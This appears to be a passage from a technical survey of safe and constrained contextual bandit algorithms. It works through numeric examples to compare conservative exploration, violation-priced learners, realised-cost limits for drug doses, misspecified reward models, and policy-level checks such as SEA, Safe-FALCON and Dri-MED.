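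That takes a long time with the published error budget, which at δ = 0.05 is about 450 after 10,000 rounds. Two cost functions in this class never differ by more than 1/8, so even 10,000 plays of the risky action could produce a total squared difference of only 156, and the set S would still contain every function it started with. Until S excludes a function, the learner plays the risky action at most 44% of the time, so the first exclusion cannot happen before roughly 90,000 rounds. The learner is safe throughout, but before the first exclusion it is safe only because the class was narrow from the beginning.

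The computation is also heavy. The first bonus depends on how likely the learner would have been to choose each action in this context in every earlier round. The learner therefore replays all its past decision rules in the new context, each with its own stored set S. For each rule, it must find the highest and lowest cost of every action and then solve a small optimisation over p. With four actions and 10,000 rounds, this takes about 400 million searches for a highest or lowest cost, unless contexts repeat and the learner can store results. Each search is a standard convex problem if the cost functions are linear in a finite list of parameters.

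### What the eluder dimension measures

The paper by Pacchiano and colleagues that introduced LC-LUCB also has a method for nonlinear functions. The method's regret bound grows with the eluder dimension of the function class, which is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but clearly disagree on that one.

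Avoiding the eluder dimension matters because a class of functions can be easy to learn by regression and still have a very large eluder dimension. Suppose there are 100 contexts in a fixed order, and an action earns a high reward up to some unknown context and a low reward after it. If the contexts arrive in order, the drop could come at any of them, so the eluder dimension is 100. The amount of data regression needs usually depends on the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, which is only 4.6 here because there are 101 functions. A bound of order √(T · 100), where 100 is the eluder dimension, is ten times √T.

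Hu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithms, that does not depend on the eluder dimension. They compare it with the earlier bound on a problem where the number of contexts grows as T^(1/4), and theirs is smaller by a factor of order T^(1/8)/log T. Leaving out constants, this factor exceeds 1 only after about 200 billion rounds, so the advantage is theoretical. The comparison is also between upper bounds, and the older method's actual regret may be lower than its bound.

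The improvement comes from the reward functions. Hu and colleagues show that their assumptions about the cost functions already keep the eluder dimension of the costs small. The main assumption is that the class of cost functions is convex, which here means that the average of any two functions in the class is also in it.

They show with an example why a small class is not enough. In each of M contexts, the learner can play a safe action that earns 0 or a risky one that earns 1. The risky action has cost 0 everywhere, except possibly in one unknown context where its cost is 1, and the cost limit is 1/2. Although there are only M + 1 possible cost functions and regression fits the data perfectly, a trial in one context gives almost no information about the others. The learner therefore can't play the risky action more than half the time in any context it hasn't tested. If the risky action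 has cost 0 everywhere and M = T = 10,000, the regret is at least 1,250 with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

### A price on violations instead of a feasible set

Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, give up the guarantee for individual rounds, but they need no known safe action and make no assumption about how contexts arrive. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, assume that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. Costs lie between −1 and 1, and a cost above zero is a violation.

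The learner keeps a running total Q of the costs incurred so far. If cost means the floor minus the protected metric, Q is the negative of the budget in Conservative UCB. An online regression model predicts the reward and cost of each action, and the learner combines them into an adjusted reward:

predicted reward − w · predicted cost, where w = 2Q/V.

V is a constant of order √(KTU), where U bounds the model's total squared error. The learner then applies inverse gap weighting to the adjusted rewards, which takes two predictions per action in each context and almost no further computation. The learner doesn't use a feasible set, and it avoids a high-cost action only once Q penalizes that cost heavily enough.

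Suppose the values of b and C in the four-action example are their values on the protected metric, and the floor is 0.45. Then b is 0.05 above the floor and C is 0.15 below it. Suppose also that b's reward is 0.50 and C's is 0.80. With K = 4, T = 10,000 and U = 1, V is 200. C's adjusted reward falls below b's when w passes 1.5, which happens when Q reaches 150. Ignoring exploration and prediction errors, the learner plays C about 1,000 times in a row before it first switches to b. From then on it plays C about a quarter of the time, which keeps Q near 150.

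### Which policy the regret is measured against

Regret depends on what the comparison policy, or benchmark, may do. Sarkar and Sinha distinguish three main kinds of feasible policy:

- An almost surely feasible policy uses only actions whose cost is at most zero in that round.
- A policy that is feasible in expectation may randomise, as long as its average cost in each round is at most zero.
- A policy that is feasible over the whole horizon only has to keep its total expected cost within a budget B, which is zero or more.

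The first kind of policy is a special case of the second, which is a special case of the third. The best policy of a broader kind earns at least as much reward, so the same learner has at least as much regret against it.

Suppose half of 10,000 visitors use desktops, where b and C have the numbers above. The rest use phones, where C earns no more than b and b again has a cost of −0.05. Costs have no noise, and B is zero.

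| Benchmark | C's share on desktops | Benchmark's total reward | Regret of always playing b | Regret of always playing C on desktops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost surely feasible | 0% | 5,000 | 0 | −1,500 |
| Feasible in expectation | 25% | 5,375 | 375 | −1,125 |
| Feasible over the whole horizon | 50% | 5,750 | 750 | −750 |

A learner that always plays b therefore has a regret of 0 or 750, depending on the benchmark. The last column shows that regret can also be negative, because the learner may break a limit that the benchmark must satisfy. Playing C on every desktop visit leaves a total violation of 500, even after counting the surplus from phones. Such a learner's regret is hard to interpret without its total violation.

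The published bounds on regret and total violation follow the same pattern. Ignoring K, U and logarithms, they are of order √T against a policy that is almost surely feasible and T^(3/4) against one that is feasible in expectation. Over 10,000 rounds, these are 100 and 1,000. The first figure is smaller partly because its benchmark is easier to match. In the example, a regret of 100 against the first benchmark is a regret of 475 against the second.

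The first benchmark may also be unavailable. Sarkar and Sinha define it by the costs that actually occur, and in the upload service, uploads sometimes fail at every video quality. A failed upload on a slow connection has a cost of 0.784, equal to the whole floor, so no policy is almost surely feasible and the √T bound has no benchmark.

Their regret bound against a policy that is feasible over the whole horizon is of order √T if costs are never negative, as when each action uses up part of a stock. A performance floor relative to a baseline requires negative costs, because a surplus in some rounds can offset shortfalls in others. When costs can be negative, they assume that contexts are drawn at random, and the bound rises to order T^(3/4) + B.

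They also consider benchmarks that stay below the limit by ε in every round. The total violation, averaged over the run, is then of order √(KTU)/ε. With ε = 0.05 and U = 1, this is smaller than the T^(3/4) bound only after about 160,000 rounds, again ignoring constants.

### Whether the guarantees cover the networks people train

Deb and colleagues prove their bounds for actual neural networks, but under restrictive conditions. The network needs a smooth activation function and a width that depends on how distinct the inputs are. Training takes a gradient step after every candidate round and keeps the weights close to their starting values, and predictions come from an ensemble of randomly perturbed copies. In their experiments, the network used the non-smooth ReLU activation, had no perturbations and was updated only every tenth round. They dropped the perturbations because earlier tests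 had found that doing so made little difference to performance and reduced computation. The proof also fails if two inputs are identical, which is common when many visitors have the same device and connection.

Hu and colleagues require the class of cost functions to be convex, which rules out most neural networks because the average of two networks is usually a larger network outside the class. Their paper allows the learner to add all such averages to the class, but the enlarged class can be far harder to learn. In their example with M contexts, the logarithm of its effective size grows in proportion to M instead of log M. The class of reward functions doesn't have to be convex, so a network could predict rewards if someone could prove a bound on its error.

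Sarkar and Sinha suggest a network trained by online gradient descent and treat its error limit U as given. U is of order the logarithm of the class size for a finite class, and d · log T for d linear features, but there is generally no proven value for a network trained in the ordinary way. The same is true of Reg in C-SquareCB and B in CS-UCCB, where the consequences are more serious because the safety test uses the number directly. If the number is too low, actions that break the constraint can pass the test, and if it is too high, the learner hardly leaves the baseline.

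A company could avoid part of this problem by training a network on past data and then freezing every layer except the last. The output is linear in the last layer's weights, so the cost functions form a convex class if the weights range over a convex set. The company could also use the ellipsoid from the linear methods. The guarantee then depends on whether the true costs are linear in the frozen network's features.

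## Limits on realised rewards and costs instead of averages

Nearly all the constraints so far apply to expected values. If the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, an action with a mean reward of 0.50 meets a floor of 0.45 but still yields 0 half the time.

The probability 1 − δ in the earlier guarantees accounts for errors in the learner's estimates, not for unlucky realised rewards or costs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same distinction. It guarantees that, with high probability, every policy used during learning has an expected total cost within the limit. A single run of such a policy can still exceed the limit.

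### What noise puts out of reach

Suppose the reward for each of the four actions in the running example is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A floor of 0.45 on the realised reward in every round then requires a click in every round. Action b gets no click half the time, and A, the best action, gets none 38% of the time, so no algorithm can meet this floor, even if it is given the exact mean of every action.

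A floor on the running total is easier to meet because luck averages out, but noise can still push the total below it. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) considered requiring the total reward received to stay above (1 − α) times what the baseline actually earned. They rejected this constraint because no learner could guarantee it. Even if the learner played the optimal policy throughout, an unlucky sequence of rewards could violate the constraint.

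The same argument applies to bandits, and to a requirement based on the baseline's expected total. A learner that plays b in every round is below the requirement after the first round with probability 0.5. After 100 rounds, it has fewer than the required 45 clicks in about 14% of runs.

Garcelon and colleagues add that allowing for luck would require extra slack of order √t, which makes the constraint looser over time. The slack grows in absolute terms but shrinks as a share of the required total. Three standard deviations are 15 clicks after 100 rounds, a third of the required 45, and 150 clicks after 10,000 rounds, about 3% of the required 4,500. Noise is therefore mainly an obstacle early on. Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm constrains the expected return of the policies it has executed, much as CLUCB constrains the expected rewards of its actions.

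### A default that pays a fixed amount

A floor on the realised total becomes achievable if the baseline action pays a known, fixed amount μ₀ every time, like a bank deposit. Each play of it then adds exactly αμ₀ to the realised budget. If rewards are never negative, the worst that a trial of another action can do is pay nothing. The learner can therefore run any standard bandit algorithm and follow its choice in round t only if

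reward received in rounds 1 to t − 1 ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t.

The learner plays the default action unless its total reward so far already meets the requirement for round t. If the total does meet it, the constraint holds even if the new reward is zero. If not, the default action adds μ₀ to the total, while the requirement grows by only (1 − α)μ₀. The constraint therefore holds with certainty, and the learner needs no confidence intervals to check it.

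Suppose b always gives a reward of 0.50, and the other three actions give a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. After playing b nine times, the learner has a total reward of 4.5, which is exactly the requirement for round 10, so it can try A. If A gets no click, the budget is back at zero and the learner has to play b nine more times. If A gets a click, the budget rises to 1.00, which allows two rounds in a row without a click before the learner has to return to b.

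Conservative UCB would also start with nine plays of b if it had no earlier data. But it counts each trial of A as worth only A's lower confidence bound. With the algorithm's simple choice of margin and δ = 0.1, that bound stays at zero for the first 26 trials, even if all 26 give a reward of 1.

Counting actual rewards also lets the learner explore more after good luck. Suppose it tries C in rounds 10 and 11 and gets two clicks, which happens 9% of the time. It can then play C twice more, and even if neither trial gets a click, its total of 6.5 is above the required 5.85. But the expected total of these choices is 9 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.30 = 5.70, which violates the constraint that Conservative UCB enforces. A limit on realised rewards protects the company's actual earnings, but it does not ensure that each choice was prudent when the learner made it.

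### Rewards without fixed means

Wu and colleagues use this test in the adversarial version of their problem, where the alternatives may give any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1. The sequence may even be designed to mislead the learner, so the learner chooses at random. An action has no fixed mean reward, so a confidence interval for it would be useless. Regret is the difference between the learner's total reward and that of the single best action in hindsight.

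The regret bound follows from the standard algorithm's own guarantee. Suppose its regret after t rounds is at most B(t). The default is one of the actions it competes with, so the learner's total is at least μ₀t − B(t). The test must therefore pass once αμ₀t exceeds B(t) + μ₀. Because B(t) grows roughly as √(Kt), this happens after about K/(αμ₀)² rounds. Each earlier round loses at most 1, which gives a penalty of order

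K/(αμ₀)²

up to logarithms, compared with K/(αμ₀) when rewards are random with fixed means. For K = 4 and a slack of 0.05, these are 1,600 and 80.

When mean rewards are fixed, a larger gap between the baseline and the best action increases the regret from each play of the baseline but reduces the number of such plays, as in the bound for CLUCB. In the adversarial case, another action may give high rewards only while the learner is playing the baseline, so the proof cannot rely on fewer baseline plays to offset the larger regret per play.

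Wu and colleagues leave open whether the larger penalty comes from their algorithm, their proof or the problem itself. The proof counts a full loss for every round up to the last default play. Counting losses only for the default plays would reduce the bound by a factor of about four, but the square would remain. They note that Lattimore's Exp3-γ algorithm has much lower regret, though it satisfies the constraint on the total only at the end of the run.

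The explicit bound is again too large to be useful over short runs. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.1, the penalty for a slack of 0.05 is about 53 million, but regret cannot exceed 10,000.

### Random rewards and a certain total

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* applies the same test to random rewards, in a method called GenCB. Its penalty for safety, which does not grow with T, is of order

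HΔ₀ / [ αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀) ], where H = Σ 1/Δᵢ over the alternatives other than the best one,

times a squared logarithm of similar quantities. The failure probability δ no longer appears, because safety is certain and the bound is on average regret.

The lower bound of Wu and colleagues still applies, since a total that always meets the minimum also meets it on average. The paper describes its bound for GenCB as matching that result. Both bounds depend on α in the same way, but GenCB's contains H where the lower bound contains K, and H becomes very large when some alternatives are almost as good as the best one. In the four-action example, H is about 10, and the explicit limit on the expected number of default plays is about 2.9 billion.

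The simulation results are more encouraging. The simulations used 24, 72 or 144 alternatives with means evenly spaced from 0.8 to 0.2, a default of 0.7 and values of α between 0.05 and 0.15. Over 50 runs, GenCB had significantly lower regret than Conservative UCB because it played the default less often. Its extra regret compared with ordinary UCB stopped growing after the early rounds. The linear version did similarly well against CLUCB.

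Because the test uses no predictions, it would also keep a neural network safe without a bound on the network's errors. Only the regret guarantee would depend on how well the network learns. The baseline could also vary with the context, as long as its reward in each context were fixed and known.

Zonlex does not meet the main condition, because its current page earns a random number of clicks. The paper allows the default's reward to vary within a known interval above zero, but the interval has to be narrow. If b's reward could be as low as 0.40, the total might fall below 0.45 after its first play. Zonlex could reduce the noise by treating a day's traffic as one round. With 10,000 visits a day, b's average reward would have a standard deviation of 0.005, a tenth of the slack. The guarantee would then be very likely to hold, but not certain, and each trial would put a whole day's revenue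 at risk.

The paper also has a version for users who dislike fluctuations. It scores rewards by ρ times their mean minus their variance, and the score of the rewards received so far must stay above (1 − α) times the default's score. The theorem requires ρ to be greater than 2/(αμ₀), which is 40 in the example. At that weight, variance hardly matters, because rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, which lowers the score only as much as a drop of 0.006 in the mean. Some of the simulations set ρ to 10, which is too low for the theorem to apply at any tolerance tested.

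### Limiting the realised cost of a dose

A limit on what happens in a single round is achievable if the learner can make both the outcome and its noise small. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study this case for actions such as drug doses. The learner sees a patient's context x and picks a dose a between 0 and 1. The outcomes are

reward = g(a) · (⟨x, θ*⟩ + noise) and cost = g(a) · (⟨x, μ*⟩ + noise).

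The function g is a known dose-response curve that rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. Doubling g(a) doubles both the mean of the cost and the size of its fluctuations. In every round, the realised cost must be at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The feasible set follows in three steps:

1. The cost exceeds τ only if the noise exceeds τ/g(a) − ⟨x, μ*⟩.
2. If the noise has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, it exceeds R√(2 log(1/δ)) with probability at most δ.
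3. A dose is therefore safe if g(a) · (⟨x, μ*⟩ + R√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

The learner does not know μ*, so it replaces the mean cost with its upper confidence bound. The estimated feasible set runs from zero up to the dose with

g(a) = min { 1, τ / ( ⟨x, μ̂⟩ + β‖x‖_V⁻¹ + R√(2 log(1/δ)) ) },

or includes every dose if the denominator is not positive. The learner gives the largest dose in this set if the optimistic estimate of the reward is positive, and no dose otherwise.

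The denominator has two margins. As data accumulate, the margin with β shrinks but the margin for noise stays the same. In the following invented example, the mean cost at full dose is 0.5, the noise is Gaussian with R = 0.2, the limit is τ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05.

| Rule | Highest g(a) | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the mean cost | 0.80 | 50% |
| Limit on the realised cost, noise known to be Gaussian | 0.48 | 5% |
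| Limit on the realised cost, general tail bound | 0.40 | 0.7% |
| The same, with a margin of 0.20 on the estimated mean | 0.34 | 0.03% |

The first rule satisfies its constraint, yet half of the patients exceed the limit. The general tail bound is stricter than necessary for Gaussian noise, but it also holds for other noise with equally light tails.

A zero dose always has zero cost, so the learner does not need to be given a safe action. If the mean cost at full dose is known to be at most 1, the learner can also start above zero, giving the first patient a dose with g(a) = 0.27. Both of these depend on the noise shrinking to zero as the dose does. If the measured cost had the same noise at every dose, step 3 in the example would become 0.5 · g(a) + 0.49 ≤ 0.4, which not even a zero dose satisfies.

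A patient given a zero dose gets no treatment, so although the method limits toxicity, it does not protect patients from doing worse than they would under the current treatment.

The model also makes exploration unusually easy. Dividing the observed cost by g(a) gives ⟨x, μ*⟩ plus noise of the same size at every dose above zero, so a thousandth of a dose is as informative as a full one. In SCLTS, smaller steps provide much less information. Real measurement error rarely shrinks in proportion to the dose, so a clinic would probably learn much more slowly than in theory.

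### What the regret bound leaves out

The regret is of order (1 + SL/τ)d√T, where S and L again bound the lengths of the weights and the context vector. The limit τ replaces the slack because the safe action has zero cost. A similar bound for nonlinear models depends on the eluder dimension.

The bound does not depend on δ, but a stricter limit can still reduce the reward. In the example, moving from a limit on the mean to one on the realised cost lowers the best permitted g(a) from 0.80 to 0.40, which halves the expected reward. None of this loss counts as regret, because Dragazis and Pacchiano compare the learner with the best policy that respects the same limit on realised cost.

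The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.05 it allows an average of up to 500 excessive costs in 10,000 rounds. A clinic that wanted at most a 5% chance of any excessive cost over those rounds could divide δ by 10,000, which would lower the highest allowed g(a) from 0.40 to 0.27.

In simulations with 5 and 10 features, the method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds at every value of τ from 0.1 to 1. A method that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 24% of rounds at the lowest limit and 13% at the highest. A large difference is expected because the second method does not try to control individual outcomes. Dragazis and Pacchiano did not report the rewards of the two methods side by side, so the comparison does not show how much the extra safety reduced the reward.

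They also used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with the current as the dose, the voltage change as the reward and the temperature as the cost. A language model turned the previous five time steps into a context of 2,048 numbers. They fitted a linear model to about 100,000 samples, treated its weights as the true ones and ran the algorithm on the remaining data. The experiment shows that the method can handle a large context, but not that it would keep a real battery below its temperature limit, because real temperatures may not follow the fitted model.

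## Checking whole policies when the reward model may be wrong

The confidence bounds in the earlier methods allow for noise in the data, but they assume that the reward model has the right form. If the model is misspecified, as when battery temperatures depart from a linear model, a learner can accept an infeasible action with high confidence.

Suppose each action has a single feature z, and the learner fits a straight line to the rewards. It has played two actions 10,000 times each, one at z = 0 and one at z = 1, and both earn 0.50. A third action, at z = 0.5, earns only 0.20, but the learner has never tried it, and the line predicts 0.50 for it. With β = 3, the margin is 0.03 at the two ends and 0.021 in the middle, where both sets of data help determine the line. The third action's lower bound is therefore 0.479, which passes a floor of 0.45.

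More data at the two ends would narrow the interval without correcting the error. Data on the third action would correct it slowly, because the line also has to fit the 20,000 earlier observations. If the learner kept playing the action while it passed the test, the test would reject it after about 2,200 plays. Using the average of the action's own rewards, with the same β, would put it below the floor after about 145 plays.

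A neural network or another flexible regression model makes such errors less likely, but its guarantee still holds only if the model class contains the true reward function. Under a cumulative constraint, the budget test of Garcelon and colleagues would limit the damage because it counts the rewards past plays actually earned, but it still relies on the fitted line to predict the next action's reward.

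### A good policy can spoil its own data

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) studies an example in which the context x is a number between 0 and 1. Action 1 earns 1 if x is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise, while action 2 always earns 0.5. The best policy switches from action 2 to action 1 at x = 0.5 and earns 0.75 on average.

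A line fitted to action 1's rewards over all contexts is 1.5x − 0.25. It is wrong almost everywhere, but it crosses 0.5 at the right point, so it leads to the best policy. That policy plays action 1 mostly where x is above 0.5, and there the action always earns 1. A line fitted to those data alone is flat at 1, so the learner plays action 1 in every context and its average reward drops to 0.5. Doing so gives it data from all contexts again, and the cycle repeats.

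Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran 50 simulations of FALCON+, an earlier algorithm that periodically refits its model to the latest batch of data. The algorithm's average regret fell at first and then rose again.

The flat line would also make a floor applied in every round ineffective. Suppose action 2 is the baseline, the floor is 0.45 and β = 3. After about 830 trials with x above 0.5, action 1 passes even at x = 0. The interval widens away from the data, but not enough to reject action 1 at x = 0, where it earns nothing.

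### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

A company can avoid modelling rewards by estimating how well a whole policy performs. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) does this with the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), designed for tasks such as web search, where a query is the context, a ranked list of documents is the action, and clicks provide the reward. SEA runs the production ranking system, learns a new policy from its logs, and switches once the data show with high confidence that the new policy is at least as good.

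The production policy has to choose partly at random, and the log has to record the probability pᵢ with which it chose each action. The learner can then estimate what another policy π would have earned:

estimate = (1/t) · Σᵢ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ.

Suppose the production policy plays b for 90% of visitors and A for 10%, and a click earns 1. To evaluate a policy that always plays A, the learner counts each click on A ten times and ignores the clicks on b. Over many rounds, the average approaches A's true mean, 0.62, whether or not the rewards fit a linear model.

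The learner subtracts a margin from this estimate, or adds it, to get a lower or an upper bound:

margin = s · √( 2 · log(2/δ) / t ) + 7M · log(2/δ) / ( 3(t − 1) ).

Here s is the standard deviation of the terms in the sum, and M is the largest reward divided by the smallest pᵢ. SEA switches to the new policy when that policy's lower bound is at least the upper bound of the policy in use. The feasible set contains policies instead of actions, and the tolerance is zero. After a switch, later candidates have to beat the new policy, and its choices supply data on actions the original policy rarely took.

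In the example, with δ = 0.05 and estimates equal to the true means, the switch happens after about 8,200 rounds. If the production policy played A for only 1% of visitors, the switch would happen after about 62,000 rounds. If it never played A, the log would contain no evidence about A. The method therefore treats the production policy's random choices as safe, which is easier to accept in a search engine than in a clinic.

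Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time t, the probability that SEA deploys a worse policy is at most 2δ, which is 10% in their experiments. This is weaker than a guarantee for the whole run, because SEA repeats the comparison in every round.

The proof also takes a bound that holds for a fixed policy and applies it to a policy the learner fitted to the same log. With a large log, the lower bound is about 2.7 standard errors below the estimate. If a learner chose the policy with the highest estimate from 1,000 equally good policies with independent estimates, that estimate would on average be 3.2 standard errors too high, so the lower bound would usually be above the policy's true value. Learning from one half of the log and testing on the other would fix this, but would mean a longer wait.

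SEA needs only a gradient step and an update of the bounds in each round. Jagerman and colleagues could not run CLUCB on their data, and say it must solve a constrained optimisation problem for every choice. When the confidence set is an ellipsoid, the simple formula given earlier solves that problem. The larger obstacle is the size of the matrix V, which would have 62,060 rows for one of their datasets.

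### Tests on classification and web search

They first turned three classification datasets, USPS (10 classes), 20 Newsgroups (20 classes) and RCV1 (53 classes), into bandit problems. The learner chose a label and earned a reward of 1 if it was correct. In a noisier version, a correct label earned 1 with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. The baselines were trained on 1% of the training data and had an accuracy of about 0.4 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.6 on the others.

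The experiments also included a variant without margins, called boundless SEA (BSEA), which switches to the new policy as soon as its estimate is higher. This resembles the common practice of deploying a model after a successful offline evaluation.

With noiseless rewards, SEA gained nothing over the baseline in the first 1,000 rounds. After a million rounds on USPS, SEA beat the baseline by about 338,000 correct labels, and BSEA beat it by about 342,000. On RCV1, the margins were 282,000 and 322,000.

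The web search experiments used three public datasets with simulated clicks and baselines trained on 0.1% of the data. In the noisiest setting, a user who looked at a document clicked on it with probability 0.4 if it was irrelevant and 0.6 if it was highly relevant. The table shows how well the final policies performed on new data. Classification is measured by accuracy after a million rounds, and search by nDCG@10, a score for the top ten results, after ten million. The offline learner trains on the baseline's log but never chooses actions. The online learner is Boltzmann exploration for classification and RankSVM, an online ranking method, for search.

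| Dataset and feedback | Offline learner | SEA | BSEA | Online learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, noiseless | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 20 Newsgroups, noisy | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| MSLR-WEB10K search, noiseless | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| MSLR-WEB10K search, noisy | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Istella-s search, noisy | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

SEA's caution kept it from making progress in either of the two noisy search experiments. This avoided a loss on Istella-s, where 89% of the documents are irrelevant, because the online method fell below the baseline early and stayed there. But SEA also missed a large improvement that the online method found on MSLR-WEB10K.

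BSEA was never unsafe in these experiments either. The experiments therefore support testing policies on logged data before deployment, but they do not show that the margins prevented any harm. All the learners started from the baseline's weights, which probably made bad deployments less likely. The margins matter more when there is less data. Suppose the candidate policy always plays C, and C gets 10% of the traffic. A single click on C in the first ten rounds is then enough to give the policy an estimate of 1.

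### Going back to an earlier policy

Krishnamurthy and colleagues let the learner use its regression model until the rewards suggest that using it does harm. Their algorithm, Safe-FALCON, works in epochs, and each epoch after the second is twice as long as the one before. It fits a model to the previous epoch's data and draws actions by inverse gap weighting, which C-SquareCB also uses.

At the end of epoch m, which has n rounds, the learner computes a lower bound on what that epoch's policy earns:

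average reward in the epoch − √( log(m²/δ′) / (2n) ).

The constant δ′ is the permitted failure probability divided by 13. Let l be the highest of these lower bounds so far. The best policy must earn at least l per round, so after t rounds the learner's total reward should not be far below t · l. The test sets a limit below t · l to allow for the first epoch, the regret that learning causes even with a correct model, and noise. If the total reward falls below this limit, the learner returns permanently to the earlier policy with the highest lower bound.

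The test uses the rewards received, so it does not depend on the regression model being right. But "safe" here is measured against the best of the learner's own past policies. Safe-FALCON takes no baseline from the company and does not guarantee a minimum performance relative to one.

The regret is of order

√(KB) · T + the regret with a correct model,

where K is the number of actions and √B is the average error of the best model in the class, measured as a root mean square under the least favourable policy. With four actions and an average error of 0.01, the first term is 0.02 per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants. Unlike the regret in the earlier bounds, this loss grows in proportion to T.

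More data cannot remove the loss caused by a misspecified reward model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct problems where every policy that uses the context only through a model in the class loses on the order of √(KB) per round. A richer class reduces the misspecification B but takes more data to fit.

The bound gives no useful protection when the model is badly wrong. In the two-action example, the best line has an average error of 0.25, so √(KB) is 0.35 per round, while always playing action 2 loses only 0.25. Safe-FALCON did better in the simulations than the bound suggests. It reverted some time after epoch 12, which began at about round 4,000, and its regret then stayed level instead of rising. Each run kept a fixed policy from then on, so it also stopped improving.

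The simulated version included a second test, on the average reward in the current epoch. Suppose epoch 13 earned 0.75 per round over 4,096 rounds, and a bad refit lowers the average to 0.50 in epoch 14. With a first epoch of two rounds and δ = 0.1, the second test needs about 560 rounds to detect the drop. The learner checks only at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on within an epoch, so it reverts after round 1,024. By then, about 500 people have received an action that earns nothing. On its own, the test on total reward would need more than 3,900 rounds.

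### Learning alongside a control group

*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) uses field trials as its motivating example. A farmer trying a new seed variety or fertiliser needs to compare it with current practice but cannot risk a much worse harvest. The paper's algorithm, Dri-MED, chooses actions for H users in each of L episodes, such as farmers over successive seasons. The reward weights outcomes by each user's known preferences, for example between high yield and low water use.

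The baseline is a control policy π₀, which may choose at random between several actions. Every action given to every user in every episode should satisfy

mean reward of the chosen action ≥ (1 − α) · average mean reward under π₀.

This constraint applies to each action, and Dri-MED estimates both sides of it from a linear model. It does not test that model against a separately measured control group, so, like the earlier methods, it would accept the third action in the opening example.

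Dri-MED also assumes that the mean effect of an action does not depend on the context and that only the noise may change over time. Das and colleagues argue that this is natural if the outcome is the difference between a treated plot and a control plot at the same site. A wet season that raises both yields equally then cancels out, but a variety that beats the control only in dry seasons would violate the assumption. If π₀ is the control itself, using differences also makes the floor zero for every tolerance α, because the average difference for π₀ is zero.

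In each episode, the learner sets a threshold at (1 − α) times an upper bound on the control policy's reward. It does not exclude the actions that fail to reach it. Instead, it multiplies an action's weight in the random draw by

exp( −ν · max{0, threshold − lower bound of the action} ).

The multiplier ν rises after the learner plays an action whose estimated reward is below the threshold, and falls otherwise. In the experiments, ν starts at 1. At that value, with a threshold of 0.45, action C in the four-action example keeps 79% of its weight and A keeps 96%. If there are actions the learner has hardly explored, it also sets aside half of the probability for them, without checking whether they are safe.

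Das and colleagues therefore bound the expected number of violations instead of ruling them out. Their bound is of order d, the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. Regret grows as d² log² T, where T = LH, multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance and divided by a gap that depends on the baseline.

The printed proof of the violation bound wrongly squares both sides of an inequality whose right-hand side is negative whenever a violation is possible. The inequality then holds in every round, so it cannot limit the number of violations.

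The experiments with Dri-MED give some support to the claim. They used 10 users, five actions, 1,000 episodes and α = 0.1, with each user's median action as the control. Over 128 runs, under four patterns of changing noise, the violation rate fell to nearly zero after an initial phase. Dri-MED's regret was about a tenth of the best competing algorithm's. None of the competitors had a safety constraint or used the preferences, so the comparison does not show how Dri-MED would perform against a method such as SCLUCB. All the data also came from a linear model.

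A larger tolerance increased Dri-MED's regret but reduced that of SCLTS. A strict performance floor prevents SCLTS from exploring, but in Dri-MED it mainly moves probability away from poor actions.

### Policy-level and action-level checks

A company with a real control group can check its learner without a reward model. Suppose it assigns a random 10% of visitors to b, which half of them click, and the rest to the learner. After 10,000 visitors, three standard errors of the difference in click rates come to 0.05, which is all the slack in the four-action example. The check requires random assignment and enough visitors, but not linear rewards or a bound on a network's error.

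SEA's comparison requires little beyond correct action probabilities in the log. SEA and Safe-FALCON both assume that future contexts resemble past ones. If more visitors start to use phones, where every action earns less, Safe-FALCON may revert even though its model is right. A control group that runs at the same time avoids this problem because the change affects both groups.

All of these checks protect the average reward across visitors. In the opening example, a policy could give the action worth 0.20 to 10% of visitors and one worth 0.50 to the rest. It would earn 0.47 on average, above the floor of 0.45, so it would pass even if its average reward were measured perfectly, although the 10% given the worse action would lose 60% of their expected reward.

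With its tolerance set to zero, SEA would reject that policy, but not one whose gains elsewhere outweigh its losses. If 70% of visitors used phones, the earlier policy of giving A to phone visitors and C to desktop visitors would raise the average from 0.36 to 0.437, and more data would strengthen the evidence for switching. SEA would then allow some users to gain at others' expense, which Daulton and colleagues wanted to prevent.

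Checking each group separately would reveal the loss, but it could require many more visits. The comparison with a control group above took 10,000 visits, so running it on a group that makes up 1% of visitors would take a million visits in total. Even then, the check would not identify which actions are acceptable for the next visitor, whereas the test on lower bounds does when its model is right.

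A company could use both the action-level test to choose the permitted actions in each context and the control group to check whether the learner's average result had fallen below the floor. If it had, the company could return to the baseline while it looked for the error in the model. To find errors that affect only some visitors, it could compare the predicted and actual rewards of each action it had recently started to use. In the opening example, that comparison would reveal the bad action after about 145 trials, but the control group would never reveal the problem if only 10% of visitors received that action.
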